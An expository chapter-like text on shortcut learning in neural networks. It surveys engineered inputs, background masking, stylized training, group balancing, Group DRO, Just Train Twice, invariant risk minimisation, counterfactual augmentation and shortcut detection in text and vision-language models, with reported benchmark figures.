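Last-layer retraining works only if the network already computes the core feature. If it doesn't, practitioners can change the input. They can add a precomputed quantity that makes the core feature more available, or remove the part of the input that carries the shortcut.

Such a change can fix different problems, which the training loss helps to tell apart:

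| Obstacle | Training loss | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Local minimum | Stuck above the lowest value | None |
| Slow direction | Still falling, perhaps very slowly | The network eventually learns the feature |
| Shortcut | Often already low | Little or no improvement once conditions change |

### Supplying the product for an XOR

In the earlier XOR task, the label is $y=-x_1x_2$, and a ReLU network can be at a local minimum where it uses only a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. Suppose we add the product $z=x_1x_2$ as another input.

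| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $z=x_1x_2$ | Label $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Without $z$, no linear score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+c$ has the correct sign in all four rows. The scores of the two rows labelled −1 add up to $2c$, as do those of the two rows labelled 1, so $c$ would have to be both negative and positive. With $z$, the score $-z$ has the correct sign in every row, so a linear classifier can solve the task, and its loss has no non-global local minima.

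The extra input also removes the ReLU network's local minimum. That point was a minimum because the effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ cancelled out among examples with the same label and shortcut value. The effect of $z$ does not cancel, because $z$ is the same for all those examples. For a unit with output weight $a_j$, the slope of the loss with respect to its new weight on $z$ is $0.0475\,a_j$, so changing that weight can lower the loss whenever $a_j$ is not zero.

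Adding the product $z$ does not guarantee that the classifier will rely on it. If the shortcut always agrees with the label, logistic regression that starts with zero weights gives the two inputs equal influence. As with the enlarged shortcut input earlier, tripling $z$ would make its influence nine times the shortcut's.

The main drawback is that someone has to know which product to supply. With 100 inputs, a parity of two inputs could be any of 4,950 products, and a parity of ten could be any of about 17 trillion.

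### Fourier features for fine detail

Some networks learn a single image by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its colour. Given plain coordinates, they produce a blurry image. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to spectral bias. The eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel fall so rapidly with frequency that fine detail could take impractically long to learn.

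Their remedy is to replace the coordinates $v$ with waves of many frequencies:

$$\gamma(v)=\big[\cos(2\pi b_1\cdot v),\ \sin(2\pi b_1\cdot v),\ \dots,\ \cos(2\pi b_m\cdot v),\ \sin(2\pi b_m\cdot v)\big].$$

The inner product of two such inputs is

$$\gamma(v)\cdot\gamma(v')=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(2\pi b_j\cdot(v-v')\big),$$

which depends only on the distance and direction between the two points. In one dimension, take two points 0.01 apart. A wave of frequency 1 contributes 0.998 to the sum, nearly the maximum of 1, while a wave of frequency 25 contributes 0. High frequencies therefore make nearby points look less alike to the network, and correcting the colour of one interferes less with the other.

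Tancik and colleagues sampled 256 frequencies from a Gaussian distribution. In the image tests, they trained each network on a quarter of the pixels and tested it on the rest. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the squared error falls to a tenth of its previous value.

| Task | Plain coordinates | Fourier features |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.32 | 25.57 |
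| Images of text | 18.40 | 30.47 |
| 3D brain scans (MRI) | 26.14 | 34.51 |
| New views of a 3D scene | 22.41 | 25.48 |

The gain on text cuts the squared error to about a sixteenth of what it was. Text benefits more than photographs do, probably because it has many sharp edges.

The range of frequencies has to suit the task. In a one-dimensional test with 32 training points, adding more high-frequency content always made training loss fall faster, but test loss was lowest at an intermediate setting. *Using Gradient to Boost the Generalization Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes the same trade-off in fluid dynamics, where too wide a range produces noisy artefacts.

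When Tancik and colleagues trained the frequencies along with the weights, gradient descent barely changed the frequencies, and the results did not improve. The researchers had to choose the frequency range by checking performance on separate data.

The obstacle here was a direction in which gradient descent learns slowly. The kernel approximation has no bad local minima, and the blur does not come from a correlation that later stops holding. But some networks in the one-dimensional test made almost no progress on the highest frequencies, and someone looking only at the loss curve could easily mistake this for being stuck in a local minimum.

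### Position encodings for addition

Adding two long numbers requires matching units with units, tens with tens and so on. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) suspected that this matching is harder for transformers, the networks behind most language models, than the addition itself. They wrote every number with its units digit first, so 28,289 + 2,719,583 = 2,747,872 became 98282 + 3859172 = 2787472.

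If the first number has $n$ digits, its $k$-th digit is at position $k$ in the sequence and the matching digit of the second number is at position $n+1+k$, because the plus sign takes up one position. The network therefore has to combine digits that are $n+1$ positions apart. In training on numbers of up to 20 digits, this distance is at most 21, but for 100-digit numbers it is 101.

Abacus encodings restart the count at the beginning of each number, so matching digits always have the same position code. During training, the count starts at a random value from 1 to 100. Training on 20-digit numbers can then cover position codes up to 119, which the network needs for longer numbers.

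The best models trained for a day on one graphics processor, using numbers of up to 20 digits, and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit additions, with an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. A standard transformer with Abacus encodings averaged 92.9% across all problems longer than those in training, up to 100 digits per number. Adding skip connections from the input to every layer and using the same layers repeatedly raised the average to 99.1%. The models worked on numbers up to six times as long as those in training, compared with 2.5 times for the previous best method.

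McLeish and colleagues also tested a simpler task that requires aligning two strings of zeros and ones but no carrying. Abacus encodings helped there too, which supports their view that alignment was the obstacle. An earlier remedy put a matching letter before each digit, which doubled the length of the answer. Its accuracy varied with the random seed, from nearly perfect on 100-digit additions to 0% on 90-digit ones.

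An engineered input can help a model handle one kind of change in the test data but hurt it on another. The team trained transformers to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits, then tested them on longer numbers or longer lists. They compared Abacus with FIRE, an encoding based on the distance between positions.

| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
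| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |

Abacus encodings identify a digit's place within its number but not the number's place in the list, which may be why they did worse on longer lists. McLeish and colleagues did not test any of this on ordinary language.

In a comparison of several architectures on addition, all the models were at or near 100% accuracy on the lengths they had seen in training, so the problem was not a local minimum. Their failure on longer numbers looks more like a shortcut, a rule that works up to 20 digits and then fails, although the experiments do not identify the rule. In multiplication, models with FIRE alone struggled with the hardest problems even within the training range. Abacus encodings helped with those problems, so they also made the training task itself easier.

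### Ladders in Go

In the board game Go, a ladder is a chase in which one player's every move threatens to capture a group of stones and the other player keeps extending the group to escape. The chase can run diagonally across the whole board, and a single stone on the far side can decide it. Beginners learn ladders early because nearly every move is forced.

Ladders, the long chases in Go, are harder for convolutional networks. Each 3×3 convolution carries information only one point further, so a signal may need 18 such layers to cross the 19×19 board. A network that deep still has to learn to follow the chase.

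The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, received the outcome of a ladder search as one of its inputs, according to its developers, whom Tryss quotes in *Deep learning and ladder blindness* on a Go forum. It therefore did not have to learn to read ladders from the stones alone. *CH-Go* (2023) counts 48 input features in AlphaGo's move-predicting network. The network predicted 57.0% of expert moves with all of them and 55.7% with only the board and the recent moves, so the extra features together made only a modest difference.

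AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, had no ladder input. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists its 17 input planes, which are grids the size of the board: eight for each colour's recent stone positions and one for whose turn it is. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), it learned ladders much later in training than other basic Go knowledge. Training was therefore slow to pick up ladders, but it did not get permanently stuck.

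KataGo, introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), brought the ladder inputs back. Four of its 18 input planes describe ladders: three mark stones that a ladder can capture, now or in the previous two turns, and one marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. KataGo's training began with a small network whose convolutions reach only 14 points. Without help from its other components, that network could not have read a ladder across the full board, however long it trained.

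Wu measured the value of Go-specific inputs by training a version without them for about two days. It reached 1168 Elo, compared with 1329 for the full program, which should therefore score about 72% in games between them. The full program needed about two-thirds as much training to reach the weaker one's rating. This test does not isolate the effect of the ladder inputs, because it also removed several other inputs, such as the number of free points next to each group, and two small adjustments to the end of the game.

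### Cropping and masking backgrounds

Masking replaces everything outside the object with a plain colour, while cropping cuts the image down to a rectangle around the object. Both remove background that a model could use as a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on Waterbirds images with plain grey backgrounds and found that masking can help substantially even without retraining.

Waterbirds is an unusually easy case because its makers had already cut out the birds. For ordinary photographs, someone has to outline each object or trust another model to do it. Cropping requires less precision but leaves some background in the corners. Both methods remove only the shortcuts that someone has noticed. For example, covering the metal token in the hospital X-rays would leave any other differences between the hospitals' images.

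If the background is partly useful, removing it lowers the accuracy a classifier can reach on similar photographs. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common. The visible part of the bird indicates the right kind in 80% of photographs, and the background indicates it in 95%, independently of how the bird looks. As with the half-hidden bird earlier, the best classifier for these data follows the background whenever the two cues disagree.

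| Birds on the matching background, in use | Accuracy with background | Accuracy with background masked |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |

In this example, masking improves accuracy only where fewer than 80% of birds are on the matching background. It would not reduce accuracy if the bird were clear enough to identify correctly 99% of the time, because the bird would then outweigh the background even without masking.

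Masking also raises the lowest possible training loss here, from about 0.16 to 0.50. A classifier that does better on new data because of masking therefore fits the training labels less well, so its improvement doesn't come from escaping a local minimum.

### Replacing textures with painting styles

Texture covers the object itself, so a mask cannot remove it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) instead repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves the shapes but breaks the link between texture and label. They called the resulting dataset Stylized-ImageNet.

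To check that the link was broken, they used networks that can only combine evidence from patches of 9×9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet, such a network included the correct class in its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. On Stylized-ImageNet, it did so only 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

They then tested the networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet chose the shape 22% of the time, compared with 81% for one trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

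| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.13% |
| Stylized images | 60.18% |
| Both | 74.59% |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ordinary images | 76.72% |

Training only on stylized images lowered accuracy by 16 points. Some of that loss must come from giving up useful texture, but some may come from testing on photographs after training on paintings. Mixed training followed by fine-tuning recovered all of the loss and raised the score on a separate object-detection test from 70.7 to 75.1. However, the 81% preference for shape was measured in the network trained only on stylized images. The most accurate network may not have relied on shape as strongly, since the final fine-tuning made texture informative again.

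Mixed training also made the networks more resistant to most of the distortions tested, including noise, snow and fog. But the network trained only on stylized images performed worse on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it may have come to depend on sharp edges, so removing one cue can increase reliance on another fragile one.

Texture is a shortcut only under conditions that change it. In ordinary ImageNet photographs, it is still good evidence of an object's class, and the original network was already accurate on them. The problem was that the training data rewarded the use of texture, not that training failed to reach a low loss. Researchers are still looking for other ways to encourage networks to use shape. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) changes the network's pooling layers instead of the images.

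### The bitter-lesson objection

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that hand-built knowledge helps at first but eventually holds a field back, and that general methods that use more computation ultimately perform better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Vision researchers once designed features such as edge detectors by hand, but deep networks later made them obsolete.

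Results from Go support this well. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and most of the engineered inputs, and the 2026 survey describes its results as proof that the human data were unnecessary. Networks can also learn useful Go concepts without being trained on them directly. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes a network that learned something like territory although it was trained only to predict the next human move.

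Wu estimates that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The speed-ups he measured separately multiply to about 3.6 times for general techniques and 2.6 times for Go-specific ones. The general techniques helped more, as Sutton would expect, but the Go-specific ones also mattered to someone with fewer than 30 graphics processors. The ladder inputs are also not a clear example of human knowledge, because a program calculates them by search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends.

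*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) accepts that programs can become superhuman without human knowledge, but notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders and that other researchers have found ways to exploit KataGo. The paper's solvers prove whether a group of stones can survive, and save time by ignoring moves outside the area that affects the proof. Such a method has an advantage over a network that is usually correct when the problem requires an exact answer.

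Sutton accepts some built-in structure. He credits modern vision networks with using only convolution and certain invariances, and convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the historical pattern but asks what range of problems it applies to.

Whether more computation helps depends partly on the kind of obstacle. It is a natural remedy for a direction that gradient descent learns slowly, and AlphaGo Zero did eventually learn ladders. It helps much less against a shortcut that agrees with the label throughout the training data, because a larger or longer run still has no examples that favour the core feature. Self-play partly avoids this problem by producing new positions in which a bad rule loses games. A fixed collection of photographs provides no new examples, so someone has to change the images or how training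 uses them.

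## Changing the data, the example weights or the objective

Many remedies for shortcuts keep the network and its inputs as they are. Instead, they change which examples training uses, how much each example counts or what the loss measures. Which remedies are available depends on what the practitioner knows about the shortcut:

| What the practitioner has | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
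| A label for the shortcut on every training example | Balancing, Group DRO | The labels cover the shortcut that matters, and every group has some examples |
| No shortcut labels on the training data | Just Train Twice | A briefly trained network errs mostly on minority examples |
| Data from several environments | Invariant risk minimisation | Only the shortcut's link to the label differs between environments |
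| A way to edit the shortcut | Counterfactual augmentation | The edit leaves the core feature intact |

### Balancing the groups

If every training example has a shortcut label, the simplest remedy is to make all the groups count equally. Subsampling randomly discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from the small groups more often, so that each minibatch contains, on average, the same number of examples from each group. With either method, the shortcut alone no longer predicts the label in the data the model trains on.

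Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared both with more complicated methods. They also tried balancing only the classes, which requires no shortcut labels. For each method and dataset, they ran 50 random combinations of training settings five times each and picked the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

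| Method | Shortcut labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Classes reweighted | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Classes subsampled | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Groups reweighted | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
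| Groups subsampled | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The only statistically significant difference among the three methods that use shortcut labels is Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Subsampling the groups leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. The networks were pretrained, which helps explain why so few images were enough. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the tasks may be too easy, or that the reweighting methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards.

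Subsampling also loses less accuracy than reweighting when training runs long. With weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighted groups but only 1.5 points with subsampled ones. This fits the maximum-margin result, in which reweighting does not affect the final classifier but removing examples can. If the majority and minority groups in the earlier calculation with memorised exceptions were the same size, and every example had its own noise vector, reversing the sign of the shortcut would only swap the two groups. The maximum-margin classifier is unique, so it must then give the shortcut no weight.

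### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. If $L_g(w)$ is the average loss in group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_w\max_g L_g(w)=\min_w\max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g(w),$$

where the group weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. An earlier algorithm trained only on that group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues sometimes found unstable. Theirs shifts the weights gradually:

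1. Draw an example from a randomly chosen group $g$ and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the network's weights, with the example's loss multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 2.0 and 0.1, and $\eta_q$ is 0.01. If the losses stayed the same, 100 updates for each group would change the weights to 0.87 and 0.13. In practice the network improves on the harder group, and the weights stop shifting once the losses are equal.

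Once the network fits all its training data, even the worst group's loss is close to zero, so the new objective has little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a much stronger penalty on large weights, or stopped training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
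| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" concludes that Group DRO does not help without extra regularisation, although even without it Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points over standard training. With standard training, the extra regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy. When a network cannot fit every example, the average loss is lowest if its errors fall in small groups. Under a strong L2 penalty, worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training images was 35.7% with standard training and 97.5% with Group DRO.

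Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

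Reweighting gives groups equal influence but does not equalize their losses. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, it came close to Group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below both standard training (66.4%) and Group DRO (77.7%). Only about 7% of the MultiNLI training examples contain the negation words, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic there because it discards most of the data to remove a mild correlation. Choosing better fixed weights may not help either. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of weights reproduces the Group DRO solution when the loss is convex, but they give a non-convex example where no weights do.

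Neither balancing nor Group DRO can help if the shortcut agrees with the label on every training example, because the minority groups are then empty.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling the shortcut in every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, instead use a network's early mistakes to guess which examples lack it:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but only for a limited number of passes.
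2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a final network on the whole dataset, with each collected example repeated $\lambda$ times.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

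On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO. On Waterbirds, the set of misclassified images included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. The reported frequencies imply that more than half of the set were waterbirds on water, a majority group. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so the method partly corrects the class imbalance. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group barely changed the result (86.0%), so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular images.

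The method's success depends on when the first network stops training. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes worked well, while much shorter or longer training gave a less useful collection. Some data may have no good stopping point. For example, the method failed on the staircases of Qiu and colleagues because networks learn parts of both features at the same time.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Sometimes the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and the shortcut is more reliable in some than in others. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses these differences to find features whose link to the label stays the same. The practical version minimises

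$$\sum_e\left[L_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dc}L_e(c f)\Big|_{c=1}\right)^2\right],$$

where $L_e(f)$ is the average loss of the score $f$ in environment $e$. The derivative is zero if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not lower the loss in that environment. The penalty therefore favours features for which the same scores are best everywhere.

The method's standard test uses the coloured digits from the spectral decoupling experiment, where colour is misleading at test time. According to *Fishr* (2021), colour agrees with the label on 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other. A model that predicts from colour alone would therefore be right on 85% of training images, while one that predicts from the digit's shape would be right on 75% of both training and test images.

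For a classifier that uses only colour, the best score has size $\ln 9\approx2.20$ in the first environment and $\ln 4\approx1.39$ in the second, so no single size is best in both. For a classifier that uses only shape, the best size is $\ln 3\approx1.10$ in each. At the best compromise for colour, 1.73, the derivative has a size of only about 0.087 in each environment. But the original experiments used a $\lambda$ of about 91,000, which makes the penalty nearly 1,400.

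If colour agreed with the label equally often in both environments, the method would have no mismatch to penalise. It also can't be applied directly to Waterbirds, which is a single training set that isn't divided into environments.

Results on coloured digits have been mixed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of the method fails on some variants. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), the method never beat standard training on another set of coloured digits, although a network trained on grey images worked perfectly. That test divided the data into environments in two ways. In one, each label had a fixed colour within an environment. If the labels never shared a colour, colour identified the label perfectly in every environment, and nothing in the method would discourage a network from relying on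 it.

### How much of the gain comes from tuning

Many of the gains shrink when researchers tune standard training more thoroughly. On Waterbirds, standard training's worst-group accuracy is 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' final comparison, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' and 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues'. Just Train Twice reached about 86% in both of the last two studies, so its advantage over standard training fell from 14 points to almost nothing. On CelebA, it went from 34 points ahead to 4 points behind. All three studies used group labels on the validation data to choose the settings, but Idrissi and colleagues searched an unusually wide range.

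These validation labels strongly affect the results. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average validation accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues ran the same check for all their methods. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Tuned with group labels | Tuned without group labels |
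|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Classes reweighted | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Groups reweighted | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Groups subsampled | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Standard training with group labels used only for tuning (73.5%) did better than Group DRO with group labels used only for training (65.6%). Just Train Twice, designed for data without group labels, did worse than standard training with no group labels at all. But it needs few labels for tuning. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, though only 76.0% with about 60.

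Tuning is also difficult when the model will face an entirely new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method for this problem is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the final model. They built DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing models. Carefully implemented standard training matched the best results across all the datasets.

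DomainBed's random hyperparameter search never uses the test environment. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this is one reason published methods often score lower on DomainBed. If the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, the model that relies on it most can look best. Part of the published methods' reported advantage may have come from information about the test conditions.

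### Editing the shortcut

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples in which only the shortcut has changed. For example, a photo of a waterbird on a lake is edited to show the same bird in a forest, and the label stays "waterbird". Unlike masking, which removes the background, these edits keep a background but break its link to the label. A validator, often another model, then checks that each edit left the core feature intact.

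*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses what happens when the validator makes mistakes. In the paper's linear model, the classifier ignores any shortcut that the edits randomise in every training example. Suppose the core feature matches the label on 90% of examples and one unedited shortcut matches it on 85%. Then the classifier is correct whenever the core feature is, whatever the values of the shortcuts, as long as fewer than 6.25% of the accepted edits have altered the core feature. If the edits cover all the shortcuts, this limit rises to 50%.

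The limit disappears if the training data contain no noise and training continues until the classifier fits every example. Suppose every waterbird photograph has a watermark, and an editor replacing the lake behind one waterbird accidentally turns the bird into a landbird. The edited image shows a landbird with a watermark but is labelled "waterbird". A real landbird with that watermark has the same features apart from the background, which the classifier has learned to ignore, so the classifier must get one of the two images wrong. In Alavi's simulation with 1,000 examples, one such error reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance for these errors.

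Alavi's method, PEEL, proposes edits, measures how much each type changes the model's score and retrains on the types that change it substantially. A person checks a sample of the accepted edits. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a version of PEEL beat the methods that use group labels when the researcher supplied the exact editing operations used to build the benchmarks. With automatically generated edits, it beat standard training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. The results with automatically generated edits are more relevant because exact edits are rarely available for ordinary photographs.

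### When there are several shortcuts

Real images can contain many shortcuts, but Waterbirds has only one deliberate one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to test methods on two at once. The task is to recognise a car's body type, and the shortcuts are the background and another object in the picture. The classes are the same size, unlike in Waterbirds, so correcting a class imbalance cannot explain an improvement. Researchers measure how much accuracy drops when only the background does not match the label, when only the object does not, and when neither does.

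Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, on both UrbanCars and ImageNet. They called this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma.

Alavi's linear model shows how results for a group can get worse even if the weight on the remaining shortcut does not change. A feature that matches the label with probability $p$ adds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the score for the correct class when it agrees with the label, and subtracts the same amount when it disagrees. Suppose the car matches the label 90% of the time, the background 95% and the other object 85%. They then contribute 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. The table gives the total score for the correct class when the car is typical of its class.

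| Group | No edits | Object randomised | Background randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree with the label | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 |
| Only the object disagrees | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| Only the background disagrees | 0.99 | −0.75 | 3.93 |
| Both disagree | −2.48 | −0.75 | 0.46 |

Without edits, the object helps the car outweigh a misleading background. Randomising the object removes that help, so the classifier starts to fail when only the background is misleading. Randomising the background instead lets the classifier get every group right, because the car alone outweighs the object. Alavi proves that in this model, extending the edits to more shortcuts never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, though it can harm other groups.

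The order in which practitioners address shortcuts therefore matters, and in this model they should start with the one that contributes most to the score. In simulations, the model correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy. The harm was less common when only half the training examples were edited, because the shortcuts covered by the edits kept some weight.

Shortcuts can also weaken each other. *MiMu* (2025) added backgrounds and watermarks to images as shortcuts. Models trained with the background shortcut did worst on new data, and those trained with the watermark did better. Models trained with both fell in between, which suggests that they relied partly on the watermark instead of the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a remedy that gives a network several final layers, trains each against a different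 shortcut, and combines their predictions.

### Finding shortcuts in text

Balancing, Group DRO and targeted edits all require someone to have identified the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern.
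2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A further test checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of some examples while preserving their meaning, and a different model checks the edits.
5. If the edits clearly lower the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label, the pattern counts as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

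The editing step is a counterfactual test that separates correlations in the data from those that a model relies on. On MNLI, the statistical tests selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Neither model relied on the pattern of a premise with "always" or "every" followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "no", although it raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold. On two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested passed the causal check. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words that express a sentiment are part of what the task measures.

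The same programs can sort training examples into groups without human labels. Retraining BERT's last layer on CivilComments data balanced across these groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with human labels. The programs found six of the eight demographic identities that define the official groups but missed "male" and "female".

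No debiasing method was best on both tasks. On HANS, the challenge set for MNLI, last-layer retraining did not help, but product of experts worked better. This method trains a simple model on the shortcuts alone and reduces the influence of examples that the simple model predicts confidently. With extra weighting to balance the groups, it raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, though results varied considerably between runs.

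The method also affects how useful the discovered patterns are. For last-layer retraining on CivilComments, UNMASK's patterns gave better results than a list of the ten most predictive words, all of which were insults. For product of experts, the word list did better, with a worst-group accuracy of 69.3% compared with 66.0% for UNMASK's patterns.

In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. But an edit can change other properties of a text along with the pattern, and UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect can overstate the influence of any single pattern. UNMASK also can't find shortcuts such as topic or writing style, which are hard to express as a simple check on the text.

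## Shortcuts in large vision and vision-language models

Vision-language models process images and text together, and people often use them on tasks they weren't specifically trained for. In those cases, there is no task-specific training dataset to search for spurious correlations, so it is harder to determine how often the models rely on shortcuts. "How often" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the share of models that show a shortcut, the share of inputs it affects, or how much accuracy drops when the shortcut is missing or misleading.

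A shortcut can lower accuracy much more in unusual settings than on average. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.2, an open model that answers questions about images, recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but only 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. If one hydrant photograph in a hundred came from such a place, this 13-point drop would lower average accuracy on hydrants by only 0.13 points. All five models they tested had gaps of this kind when averaged over many objects.

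### Questions selected from a model's errors

A benchmark built from known errors cannot give the share of inputs that a shortcut affects, because its makers chose the inputs for being errors. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built such a benchmark from the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
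2. GPT-4o then reviewed these errors, blamed a shortcut for 1,717 of them and named the likely cue.
3. Human reviewers accepted 194.
4. For each of these, an image generator produced ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer.
5. The researchers kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was at least 30 points more accurate without the cue.

In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

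The 124 questions make up 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.2% of all the questions, but neither figure measures how common shortcuts are. The procedure misses any shortcut that GPT-4o did not suggest and every case where a shortcut led to the right answer. With only ten images, it may also produce some false positives. If a cue had no effect and three models each got a random half of the images right, at least one would show a 30-point gap about 35% of the time. The actual chance of a false positive is probably lower, since a model tends to answer similar images in the same way.

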